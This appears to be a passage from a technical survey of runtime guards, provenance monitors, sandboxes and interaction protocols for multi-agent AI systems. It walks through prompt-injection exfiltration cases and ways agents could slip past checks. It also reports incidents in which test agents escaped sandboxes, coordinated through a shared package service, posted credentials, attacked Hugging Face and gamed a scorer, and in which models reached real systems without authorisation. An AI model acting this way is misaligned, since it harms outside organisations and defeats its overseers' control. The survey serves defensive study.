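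CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), limits the flow of data in advance. Palumbo and colleagues describe it as making a plan and then executing it, which separates the choice of steps from the data that passes through them. If the plan is to read a document, summarise it and send the summary to the user, an instruction hidden in the document cannot add a step because the plan is already fixed. A fixed plan is less suitable when the right next step depends on the document's contents.

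### Guards that are themselves language models

Some systems use language models to judge the vague terms in a rule, such as "sensitive information". *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system of this kind, ShieldAgent, which turns policy documents into logical rules and estimates the probability that an action is safe. ShieldAgent checks only tool calls, while the QuadSentinel system also checks messages between agents, so it can stop a malicious instruction before another agent receives it.

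QuadSentinel uses four components to check agents' actions. Suppose an agent tries to publish a password-like key in a public repository. A state tracker determines which statements are true, in this case "the content is sensitive" and "the action makes content public". A policy verifier applies the rule that the two must not both be true. A threat watcher keeps a risk score for each agent, based on its past behaviour. A referee uses the violation and the score to make the final decision.

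The logical step is exact, but one language model supplies the facts and another gives the verdict. To save time, the state tracker updates only the statements most relevant to the current message and those the tool's rules require. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled attacker might word an input so that the state tracker misreads it.

On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless variants, QuadSentinel caught 85.2% of the unsafe cases and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the safe ones. A version with a single referee caught every unsafe case but blocked 34.1% of the safe ones. Because QuadSentinel can miss unsafe cases, it reduces the risk of forbidden actions but does not guarantee that none happen.

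### FORGE's event graph

FORGE covers groups of agents by recording each action's provenance, meaning the earlier messages, data and actions that may have influenced it. It stores this record as a graph whose nodes are events (messages, tool calls and tool results), with an arrow from each event to the later events that may depend on it.

The arrows follow the happens-before order, which Lamport introduced in 1978 for computers that exchange messages. An event u happens before an event v if

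- the same agent or tool produced u and then v,
- whoever produced v had already received the message u, or
- u is a tool call and v is its result.

Also, if u happens before v and v happens before w, then u happens before w. Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other, even if one has an earlier time stamp.

The graph is more precise than a chronological log. Suppose one agent reads a suspicious web page at 10:00, and another agent that has had no contact with it sends an email at 10:05. The log lists the web page first, but the graph has no path from the page to the email. In the coding demonstration, the graph also prevents an agent from evading the scan by running it before editing the code, because a scan counts for an edit only if the scan depends on that edit.

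Policies are written in Datalog, a rule language developed for querying databases. Its rules can refer to themselves, so a short policy can follow a chain of events of any length. Evaluation always finishes because the number of recorded events is finite and the engine stops when it can derive nothing new.

### A worked example: the document and the secret file

In Palumbo and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document and then a secret internal file, and then proposes an email to that address.

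An outside email may be harmless, and so may reading the file. The policy forbids only the combination:

- Tainted(e) if e is untrusted input.
- Tainted(e) if e depends on an event e′ and Tainted(e′).
- HasSecret(e) if e is sensitive input.
- HasSecret(e) if e depends on an event e′ and HasSecret(e′).
- Deny(a) if a sends something outside, Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a).

The vendor's document is untrusted, so it is labeled tainted, and the secret file is labeled sensitive. The proposed email depends on both, so it receives both labels and FORGE blocks it. The engine does not have to determine whether the agent followed the hidden instruction or proposed the email for another reason.

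Now suppose the permissions are split between two agents. A research agent can read outside documents but cannot access internal files. A finance agent can read the company's accounts and send email but never opens outside documents. An instruction hidden in an outside document makes the research agent ask the finance agent to send the accounts to an "auditor".

| Event | Depends on | Tainted | Has secret |
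|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The research agent receives the vendor's document | – | yes | no |
| 2. It asks the finance agent to email the accounts | 1 | yes | no |
| 3. The finance agent asks to open the accounts | 2 | yes | no |
| 4. The accounts file arrives | 3 | yes | yes |
| 5. The finance agent proposes the email | 2, 3, 4 | yes | yes |

FORGE blocks the email because the message in row 2 carries the research agent's taint to the finance agent. A check that covered only the files each agent had read would let the email through, because the finance agent, which read the secret file, never read an untrusted document itself. The research agent did read one, but it sends no email.

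The same rule would have allowed the finance agent to email the accounts to the tax office before it heard from the research agent. The email would have contained secret data, but nothing untrusted would have influenced it. A company needs a stricter rule if it also wants to stop such emails.

The graph deliberately overestimates influence. FORGE cannot determine which parts of a conversation affected a model's answer, so it treats each answer as depending on everything in the conversation. After the research agent's message, everything the finance agent does in that conversation is tainted, and so is everything done by the agents it writes to. In a busy group, most agents could soon carry both labels, and the rule would then block all their outside email.

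### The two conditions of the guarantee

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, under two conditions. The first is complete mediation, which any reference monitor needs. The second is faithful observation, which means that the monitor's facts must correctly describe the relevant events, dependencies and identities.

Mediation and observation can both fail. A program escapes mediation if it opens its own network connection without the libraries that FORGE wraps. Observation fails if an arrow is missing from the graph. For example, the research agent might leave its request in a shared notes file instead of sending a message. If nothing in the graph connects its writing of the note to the finance agent's reading of it, the taint stops at the file and the forbidden email goes out. An extra arrow can only cause unnecessary blocks under this policy.

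Palumbo and colleagues assume that FORGE records each event before anything else can use it. A function that starts several tasks at once may break this assumption, and the monitor may then base its decision on an incomplete graph.

The trusted base consists of the wrappers, the software that maintains the graph, and the monitor with its policy engine.

### What the experiments found

Palumbo and colleagues ran four tests with measured results.

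| Test | Agents' models | Size | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a secret file by email | GPT-4.1-mini | 5 attacks per policy | 5 thefts | none |
| Unauthorised database access in a drug-safety system | GPT-4.1 | 15 trials | 40 accesses | none |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 4,745 attacked runs | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Airline tasks completed | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 600 trials | 74.7% | 81.5% |
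| Retail tasks completed | the same three | 1,368 trials | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Only the test of the drug-safety system, MALADE, involves several cooperating agents. Its five specialised agents answer questions such as whether beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack. One of them may look up drug labels in a US Food and Drug Administration database, but only if the user has the right role and a supervisor has approved that agent in its current session.

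Without FORGE, the agent queried the database 40 times without approval. With FORGE, the monitor blocked each of the agent's 40 unapproved attempts, and the agent then obtained approval and carried on. All 15 answers were correct in both versions. The average trial took 67.3 seconds with FORGE and 59.4 without.

These 15 trials covered only three questions. The agent also received feedback instructing it to keep calling the approval tool until it received approval. The experiment therefore shows that FORGE can enforce the order of approval and access, but it does not test whether the approval step would have rejected a bad request.

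The airline and retail tasks come from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent for help. In the 33 combinations of airline task and model where FORGE blocked at least one action, the success rate rose from 38.6% without FORGE to 69.7% with it. In the other 117 combinations, it stayed at 84.8%. A block can help an agent because it prevents a mistake, such as booking a suitcase the customer did not ask for, and comes with an explanation of what to do instead. However, Gemini's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

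The benchmark scores agents mainly on the final state of the database, so an agent can break the rules and still succeed. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before the customer had logged in, which the rules forbid, and 13 of these trials still received full marks. FORGE's guarantee covers only the rules written into its policy. That policy left out the benchmark's rule allowing only one tool call at a time, and airline agents made several calls at once in about a third of the turns in which they used tools, with or without FORGE.

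### Tracking single values instead of whole conversations

The AgentDojo test shows the drawbacks of taint rules and how a finer policy can reduce them. AgentDojo hides attackers' instructions in tool results, such as emails and web pages. The figures below come from agents that received the user's request again after each batch of tool results. Repeating the request had already reduced successful attacks from 25.2% to 14.1%.

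| Protection | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Plus a list of tools chosen for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Plus FORGE with a policy for whole conversations | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Plus FORGE with a policy for single values | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The policy for whole conversations comes from FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues (2025). The policy blocks every consequential action once an agent has read something untrusted, so an agent can do little after opening one outside email. It also blocks agents from sending confidential data to destinations without clearance.

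The policy for single values checks where each input to an action came from. An agent that has read an untrusted web page may still send an email if the recipient's address comes from the user's request or a trusted record. The policy also requires that the user asked for that kind of action, such as a deletion, and checks the item the action affects.

The last check is difficult when the user does not name the item. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, the file's name comes from a tool result, where an attacker may have placed other names. The monitor therefore finds the largest file in the list and compares it with the agent's choice. An agent could get round this check by reading the list again after the deletion, because a different file would then be the largest and appear to match the request. A further rule blocks the deletion unless the file is the largest in every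 list the agent has read.

Most of the remaining 0.9% were attempts that FORGE had blocked but AgentDojo still counted. Only 10 of the 4,745 attacks (0.2%) took effect, all by making the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in its answer to the user. FORGE did not check these answers because they involved no tool call.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo found a similar limit when they applied ContrAgent to recorded AgentDojo runs of 22 models. Of the attacks ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. The rest used tool calls whose inputs were all legitimate values, so the monitor detected no violation.

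The FORGE results depend on one standard type of attack and on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. An attacker who had studied the policy might find gaps that this attack missed. Completion rates may also differ for newer models, which could be better at finding a permitted route after a block.

### Who writes the policy

A developer or the company that runs the agents usually writes the rules. Palumbo and colleagues wrote several dozen rules for the airline and about as many for the shop. Writing rules takes skill, so several teams have tried using language models to translate written policies into rules. Translation errors matter because the monitor enforces an incorrect rule as strictly as a correct one.

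Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. For household robots, 95.56% of the rules' warnings were correct, but the rules identified only 70.96% of the hazards. For self-driving cars, the rules prevented law-breaking in 5 of 8 scenarios.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a more careful procedure on the airline policy. A language model splits the policy into numbered requirements and writes at least one rule for each. A separate step translates every rule back into plain language without access to the original, then compares the translation with the original. The model then revises the rules until they give the same results as a language-model judge on recorded conversations.

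They repeated the procedure five times and tested each resulting policy on three new tasks, with five trials per task. Two policies did as well as the hand-written one, which passed all 15 trials. The worst passed 10, because it blocked a legitimate cancellation in every trial of one task.

The mistake was in how the policy combined conditions. The airline allows a cancellation if

the ticket is in business class, or the airline cancelled the flight, or the customer booked within the last 24 hours, or the customer has insurance and a covered reason.

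A covered reason, such as illness, matters only for insurance, but the faulty translation required one for every cancellation. The monitor would therefore have blocked a business-class passenger who simply changed plans from cancelling, even though that passenger had the right to cancel.

The checks missed this because the recorded conversations contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge considered all three forbidden. A rule that blocked every cancellation would therefore have matched the judge's verdict each time. The judge and the translator also used the same model, so they could agree on the same misunderstanding. A person reviewing the rules can supply the missing cases, for example by asking what should happen to the business-class passenger.

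The default verdict determines what happens when a translation omits a rule. If the default is to allow, an omitted prohibition lets forbidden actions through, perhaps unnoticed. If the default is to deny, an omitted permission blocks legitimate work, which users are more likely to report.

### Whose rights apply when agents delegate?

When an agent creates a sub-agent to do part of its task, the simplest arrangement is for the sub-agent to inherit all of its creator's rights. But then a sub-agent whose only job is to summarise a web page might also be able to send money, and an instruction hidden on the page could cause it to do so. The principle of least privilege would give the sub-agent only the right to read the page.

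Restricting each agent's rights is not enough, because one agent can use another's. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Suppose a support agent is allowed to read customer records but not issue refunds, and a refund agent is allowed to issue them. A customer could persuade the support agent to ask the refund agent for a refund that the customer is not owed.

| Rights that count | May the refund agent pay? | Drawback |
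|---|---|---|
| The refund agent's | yes | anyone who can persuade the support agent can obtain a refund |
| Only those that both agents have | no | the support agent cannot arrange a justified refund either |
| The refund agent's, together with an approval of this refund | only with the approval | someone has to examine each request |

Counting only shared rights is the most cautious arrangement. If R₁, …, Rₙ are the rights of the agents along a chain of requests, the last agent may use only

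R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

A request can then never gain rights when one agent passes it to another. However, people often set up specialised agents because the others lack certain rights, and this arrangement would make those specialists useless to the rest of the group.

FORGE leaves the choice to whoever writes the policy, and the event graph supplies the information needed to apply it. In MALADE, the database agent needs both the user's role and an approval of its own. Each lookup that another agent delegates to it starts a new session, and approvals from earlier sessions no longer count.

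An approval also has to match the action it is for. FORGE's airline policy requires a customer to confirm before the agent changes a booking, but it accepts any earlier confirmation in the conversation, so an agent could use a "yes" about one flight to change another. The retail policy is stricter and accepts an earlier confirmation only if the agent's proposal matched the action and concerned the same order.

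Palumbo and colleagues also studied delegation in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves several people through different messaging services. They split it into four agents, one each for the owner, the owner's manager, the project team and an outside client, and gave each agent a separate memory. The policy allows four of the 12 possible ways for one agent to query another.

A list of which agents may query each other can still allow an agent to get information indirectly from one it may not query. The client's agent may not query the owner's personal agent, but it may query the project agent, which may query the personal agent. FORGE therefore also checks the answers. The project agent may answer the client only if a vice-president's approval is among the events that led to the answer. The personal agent may tell others when its owner is free, but not why the owner is busy.

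In one demonstration, the manager's agent asked whether the owner, Alex, was free that week. The personal agent's first answer mentioned doctor's appointments and stress about a failed pitch, so FORGE blocked it. The model then tried again with only its rejected answer and the reason for the block, so it could remove details but not look up new ones. Its second answer gave only the times. A language model judged whether an answer contained reasons, so clever wording could get private information past it, whereas the vice-president's approval is an exact check that rewording cannot get around.

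Rights can also spread if agents hold passwords or access keys, because one agent can pass a key to another, which may then use it in ways the monitor does not control. FORGE can instead add the key to a web request after approving the request, so no agent needs a copy. This works only if agents cannot get the key elsewhere, such as from a file on the same machine.

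## What does a sandbox guarantee when many agents run inside it?

Keeping access keys out of agents' reach requires a sandbox as well as a permission check. A sandbox can separate a group of agents from the outside world, or separate the agents from one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past both kinds of boundary.

### What the operating system enforces

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does much of its work by running shell commands, which are written instructions to the operating system. According to Anthropic's documentation, a permission check evaluates the text of a command before it runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on the program as it runs, even if the program does more than its name suggests. If a user approves a script called "test" without reading it, the sandbox's limits still apply to every file the script opens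 and every other program it starts.

These limits apply to several kinds of resource:

- **Files.** By default, commands can write only to the project's folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The user can also stop them from reading particular files.
- **Network destinations.** Commands have no direct route to the network. Their traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program that checks where each connection leads.
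- **Credentials.** Users can hide files and settings that contain passwords or keys. In the cloud version, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's key to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the agent receives only a credential with limited rights.

Many sandboxes also set quotas on memory, processor time or requests.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes file isolation and network isolation as separate boundaries that protect each other. Without file isolation, a command could change the settings that limit later commands, and without network isolation it could send any file it can read to an outsider.

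Sandboxes differ in how much of the agent they enclose. Anthropic compares several kinds in a guide for developers.

| Kind of sandbox | What it encloses | What the guarantee leaves out or depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox | shell commands and the programs they start | the agent's file tools, web tools and add-ons run outside it |
| Container | the whole agent program | the core of the operating system, which the container shares with its host |
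| Virtual machine | the whole agent program and its own operating system | the software that runs the virtual machine |

For every policy π, a working sandbox guarantees that no program inside it reaches a file or destination that the limits exclude. But someone first has to switch the sandbox on and set the limits correctly. Claude Code's command sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but it can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.

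### Harm through permitted channels

Anthropic's guide warns that an agent in any sandbox with network access can still leak data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage the project's code. An agent allowed to read a customer list and connect to one outside server can send the list to that server. The network limit restricts where data may go, but not which data or for what purpose. Enforcing rules about purpose requires the permission checks that examine individual tool calls.

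An agent can take unauthorised actions through a channel that its sandbox permits, as a case from August 2026 shows. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The network boundary therefore didn't fail, since it wasn't meant to keep the model offline.

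### Isolating the group and isolating its members

An engineer can work out what a set of sandboxes isolates by drawing an arrow from x to y wherever x can pass data to y through a message, a file or a request. The agents can't send anything to the outside world if no path of arrows leads there from any of them, and they can't communicate with each other if no path leads from one agent to another.

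Suppose agents 1 and 2 have separate sandboxes without internet access, but both can use the same folder. This creates the path

agent 1 → folder → agent 2.

Each agent stays within its own limits, yet the two can exchange messages. If a shared service replaces the folder and can download from the internet, there may also be a path

agent 1 → service → internet.

The way the service handles agent 1's requests determines whether agent 1 can follow that second path. The service is therefore part of the trusted base, even if its designers didn't intend it to provide security.

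| Arrangement | Can agents reach the outside? | Can agents reach one another? |
|---|---|---|
| One sealed sandbox for the whole group | no | yes |
| One sealed sandbox per agent | no | no |
| One sealed sandbox per agent, plus a shared folder | no | yes |
| One sandbox per agent, each with open internet access | yes | yes, through any website where both can post |

Developers' products often use the first of these arrangements for agents that are meant to cooperate. Anthropic's platform for groups of agents gives each agent its own conversation history, but all agents in a session share one sandbox, file system and credential store. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers sandboxes in which several sessions can run side by side. In *Session management*, Cloudflare compares these sessions to terminal tabs on one computer and warns that they are not a security boundary between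 users.

Giving each agent its own conversation keeps agents from distracting each other, but agents in the same sandbox still share access rights. If the research agent and the finance agent from the earlier example run in one sandbox that contains the company's accounts, the research agent can open the accounts too, and an instruction hidden in an outside document could make it do so. Least privilege therefore requires a separate sandbox for each agent, or at least for each set of rights.

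### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were each supposed to have their own sandbox while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the test environment gave each run its own container and controlled its network access separately. Agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that stored copies of public software.

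On 8 July, OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. Some of them found they could leave each other messages in the package service. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the resulting message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

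Similar events had begun two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | exchanged messages through the package service during training, and some reached the internet | a team noticed some of this activity |
| 26 June to 4 July | took control of the service and overloaded it | after an alert on 27 June, staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
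| 5 to 7 July | – | took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 8 to 9 July | found a new way to exchange messages and reached the internet again | – |
| 10 to 13 July | used exposed credentials to break into Hugging Face | – |
| 19 to 21 July | took over more of OpenAI's research systems | investigated an alert, stopped the test and disclosed the incident |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says its incident managers did not recognise the significance of the messages between agents in early July.

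### Which assumptions failed at OpenAI

The separation between agents failed first, because the normal design let them reach each other through the package service. METR explains that the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could notice that others were installing software at the same time. An agent could post on the main message board with only the minimal permissions for installing packages. OpenAI likewise states that agents built the board in May with credentials it had given them, without exploiting a weakness.

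Complete mediation also failed. On 9 July, an agent broke out of its sandbox into the surrounding virtual machine and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection, but the agent then got around them by exploiting a previously unknown weakness to reach the internet through the package service.

The early July repairs fixed specific weaknesses but left the agents with a shared service, which may be why the repairs held for only about a day after testing resumed. Removing the service from the arrow diagram would have removed all the paths through it, including paths nobody had discovered yet.

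A simple calculation shows why separation between agents also matters for the boundary with the outside world. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

If the agents can't communicate, two of them get out on average. If they share a message board and one agent posts a way out, every agent that reads the post can use it. In July, an agent found credentials for Hugging Face and posted them on a shared message board, where agents in other runs could use them.

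### How the agents used the message board

Most of the trouble began with tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to get a pass from the automatic scorer without solving them.

METR found that the agents organised this search as a group. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. The agents also developed rules for stopping or vetoing each other's actions. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. The group reached milestones that METR believes no single agent could have reached. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI emphasises the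 search for ready-made solutions.

Shared storage also connected the agents in other ways. They replaced a trusted piece of software in the package service with their own version, which another test could have loaded and run. OpenAI found no evidence that any test did. In a separate run on 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain control of the service. Separate sandboxes therefore don't isolate runs at different times unless someone clears the shared storage between runs.

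Clearing the storage may still not be enough, because training can preserve what agents have learned. OpenAI had trained the model behind much of the attack while the earlier message board was in use. It reviewed one of the training runs and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training progressed. OpenAI believes this habit made it more obvious to the agents that they could use the package service as a message board.

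METR's numbers are approximate. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. A small part of the relevant communication was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. Much of the account of earlier warnings and later repairs depends on claims in OpenAI's own report, which METR did not check.

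### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

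Here, the assumption that the sandbox was configured correctly failed. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left internet access open, so the models could get online without breaking through a boundary. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a prompt doesn't block a connection. Neither company had checked every route to the internet beforehand or monitored the runs in real time.

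Without such checks, a missing boundary can go unnoticed for months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic because the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for about three months. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident from January, which the first search had missed and which came to light in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these four.

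All four incidents involved agents working alone, so they did not test the separation between agents. But they show that an operator can't count on an agent to stop at a boundary that isn't enforced. One research model ended its attack when it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran parts of that case, the model continued in most of the new runs. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It now also blames the models for recklessness and for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

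### What the companies changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment and required every run there to use a small virtual machine. Its new design has two independent layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster. High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another system, and technical controls should keep them from changing their own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that runs still share. These measures address both kinds of path in the arrow diagram, as long as no remaining service reconnects the agents.

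Other changes assume that some boundary will fail. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to all runs that use tools. When the monitor raises a serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That claim comes from a test on a known incident, so it is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch an attack that looks different.

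Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to

- run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, with a connection only to the model itself,
- keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox,
- verify the configuration before every test,
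- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin, and
- confirm that each task can be solved.

The last requirement addresses the cause of much of the activity on OpenAI's message board. The first requirement would also separate the agents from one another if each had its own sandbox and the connection to the model carried no data between them.

Anthropic added a classifier that blocks a tool call if the call appears to be an escape attempt or if the agent unexpectedly has internet access. In the later assessment, this kind of live monitor reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. A monitor that reviews the models' reasoning after a run would have missed the malicious package case, because it treated as true the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

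## What can the rules of interaction enforce on unknown agents?

A sandbox can only confine agents that run on the operator's own machines. In an online market, a buyer's agent may run on another company's computers, where the market's operator cannot restrict it or see what it has read. The operator can still decide which messages take effect. For example, it can ignore all bids from unregistered traders, whatever kind of agent sent them.

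An interaction protocol can provide guarantees about the messages a group of agents accepts, even when the agents' inner workings are unknown. Those messages may still lead to a bad result.

### Electronic institutions

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes software for groups whose members are unknown in advance, come and go, pursue their own interests and may even be fraudulent. Human societies manage such people with institutions, and the software supports an electronic counterpart.

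An electronic institution gives each agent a role and divides the group's activity into scenes, meetings that each follow a protocol. In the paper's example, traders enter a meeting room, where a trade manager waits until enough of them are interested in the same goods. The manager then opens a trading room, which the traders enter as buyers or sellers.

The protocol of a scene is a graph whose nodes are states of the conversation. The conversation follows an arrow from one state to another when an agent sends a certain kind of message or a time limit expires. An arrow can also have conditions that refer to earlier messages. For example, the rules can allow buyers to accept only the lowest offer after a round of bidding.

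Agents in the institution never contact each other directly. The AMELI software receives every message and checks whether it fits an arrow from the current state and meets any conditions on that arrow. If it does, the scene moves to its next state; otherwise, AMELI filters the message out.

This filtering is a form of regimentation, because an invalid message can never take effect. Let q be the current state and m a message. The mediator computes

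new state = δ(q, m) if the rules define a next state for m in q, and q otherwise.

The agents can only choose which messages to attempt, so every change of state follows a rule, whatever their policies π₁, …, πₙ. The argument resembles the one for shields but is simpler, because a market can always discard a message and leave its state unchanged.

Complete mediation is also easier to achieve, because the institution defines which acts count. Two traders may talk over some other channel, but a bid they agree on there has no effect in the auction until one of them submits it. This advantage disappears for acts that take effect without the institution, such as a payment outside the market.

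Institutions can also impose obligations, such as a duty to pay after winning an auction. AMELI keeps a list of each agent's open obligations, but filtering messages cannot make an agent pay. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore distinguish between regimentation, monitoring with sanctions, and the revision of rules that have failed.

### One controller per agent

A central mediator can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole group stops. In *Law-Governed Interaction*, Minsky and Ungureanu instead assign each agent a trusted controller. All controllers apply the same law, but each decides using only its own agent's messages and a small record about that agent, which the agent cannot alter.

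In one example, many clients use one database. Each client has a budget, each query uses one unit, and clients may give units to each other. When a client sends a query, its controller checks the budget. If any units remain, the controller subtracts one and forwards the query. Otherwise, it blocks the query. No controller needs to know any other client's budget.

The same method can enforce the cap of 10,000 a day on payments to one supplier without a shared counter. The company gives each of its five purchasing agents a budget of 2,000 for that supplier. Agent 1 has a bill of 3,000, so agent 2 transfers 1,000 of its budget to agent 1.

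| Event | Agent 1's budget | Agent 2's budget | Agents 3 to 5, together | Paid to supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of day | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Agent 2 transfers 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Agent 1 pays 3,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |

Each row adds up to 10,000, including budget in transit between controllers, so a lost message can only leave part of the cap unused. A sixth agent can join with a budget of zero and receive units from the others, which fixed individual limits would not allow. The method works because the company can divide the cap into portions. It would not work for a rule such as "no agent may bid more than the current average", because an agent's controller has no access to the other agents' bids.

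Minsky and Ungureanu make obeying the law a condition of using the database, which accepts only messages that arrive through controllers. Their paper covers inadvertent violations, such as those caused by bugs, and leaves malicious ones to separate work. If agents are hostile, the database must also be able to recognise genuine controllers, and the agents must be unable to tamper with those controllers. Tampering is a serious concern because a controller may run on the same machine as its agent.

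### Replacing the agents but keeping the rules

Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested whether an institution's guarantees depend on its members. They built a simulated mining settlement in which five agents draw water, dig ore and haul goods. A program checks each attempted act against the state of the simulated world, then either adds it to a shared history or refuses it and gives a reason.

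The researchers disabled parts of the agents' software, shut agents down mid-task, replaced them all with a language model, and fed them false information. In every run, the institution rejected all invalid acts and never accepted the same work twice or a false claim of completion. Restarted agents could recover their duties from the shared history.

The agents' efficiency did change. In one test, the researchers told every agent about a batch of goods that did not exist. Agents that trusted the source made roughly 900 futile attempts per run to act on the claim, while agents that distrusted it made none. The institution refused all 5,455 attempts that reached it, so the rules protected the shared record, but they could not prevent the wasted effort.

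None of the agents looked for a way around the rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about hostile members. All 2,581 of the language model's claims of completed work were true, so they did not test the check for false claims.

### A refund between three parties

Session types specify who may send what to whom, and in what order. "Send an integer, receive a yes or no, end" is a simple one. With several parties, designers write one global protocol and project it, deriving the part that each party has to follow. If every party is an ordinary program, a tool can check each program's code against its part in advance. A language model can't be checked this way (Sikaroudi, 2026, *Concordat*), so a monitor has to enforce the model's part while it runs.

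Consider a refund of 80 for a jacket, with separate agents for the customer, the shop and the bank:

1. The customer sends the shop "request 80".
2. The shop sends the customer "accepted" or "refused".
3. The shop sends the bank "pay 80" if it accepted, or "close" if it refused.
4. After "pay 80", the bank sends the customer "paid 80".

Projection produces three local protocols.

| Party | Its part of the protocol |
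|---|---|
| Customer | send a request to the shop, then receive "refused" and stop, or receive "accepted" and later "paid" |
| Shop | receive a request, then send "refused" and "close", or send "accepted" and "pay" |
| Bank | receive "close" and stop, or receive "pay" and send "paid" |

The bank doesn't see the shop's answer to the customer, so without the "close" message it could not tell a refusal from a delay. Projection therefore works only if every participant whose next step depends on a choice learns of it. ZipperGen, a framework for language-model agents described in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026), adds the necessary messages automatically.

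Each monitor compares its agent's messages with the agent's part of the protocol.

| What happens | Which monitor stops it? |
|---|---|
| The customer sends "pay 80" to the bank | the customer's, because only the shop may send "pay" |
| The bank sends "paid 80" before the shop has sent "pay 80" | the bank's |
| The shop receives "request 80" and sends "pay 800" | the shop's, if the protocol requires equal amounts |
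| The bank receives "pay 80" and never answers | none |
| The shop accepts, although the customer has kept the jacket | none |

If all three monitors work and the network delivers messages reliably and in order, the messages always form the beginning of a permitted conversation. This guarantee does not cover the last two rows, because a silent bank violates a liveness property and the jacket's location appears in no message.

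If the shop's monitor is missing, the bank's monitor accepts "pay 800" because it never received the request for 80. The group's safety depends on each party's monitor, as it does with contracts between shields. The bank can avoid this dependence if the protocol also sends it the original request.

### Offering the model only valid choices

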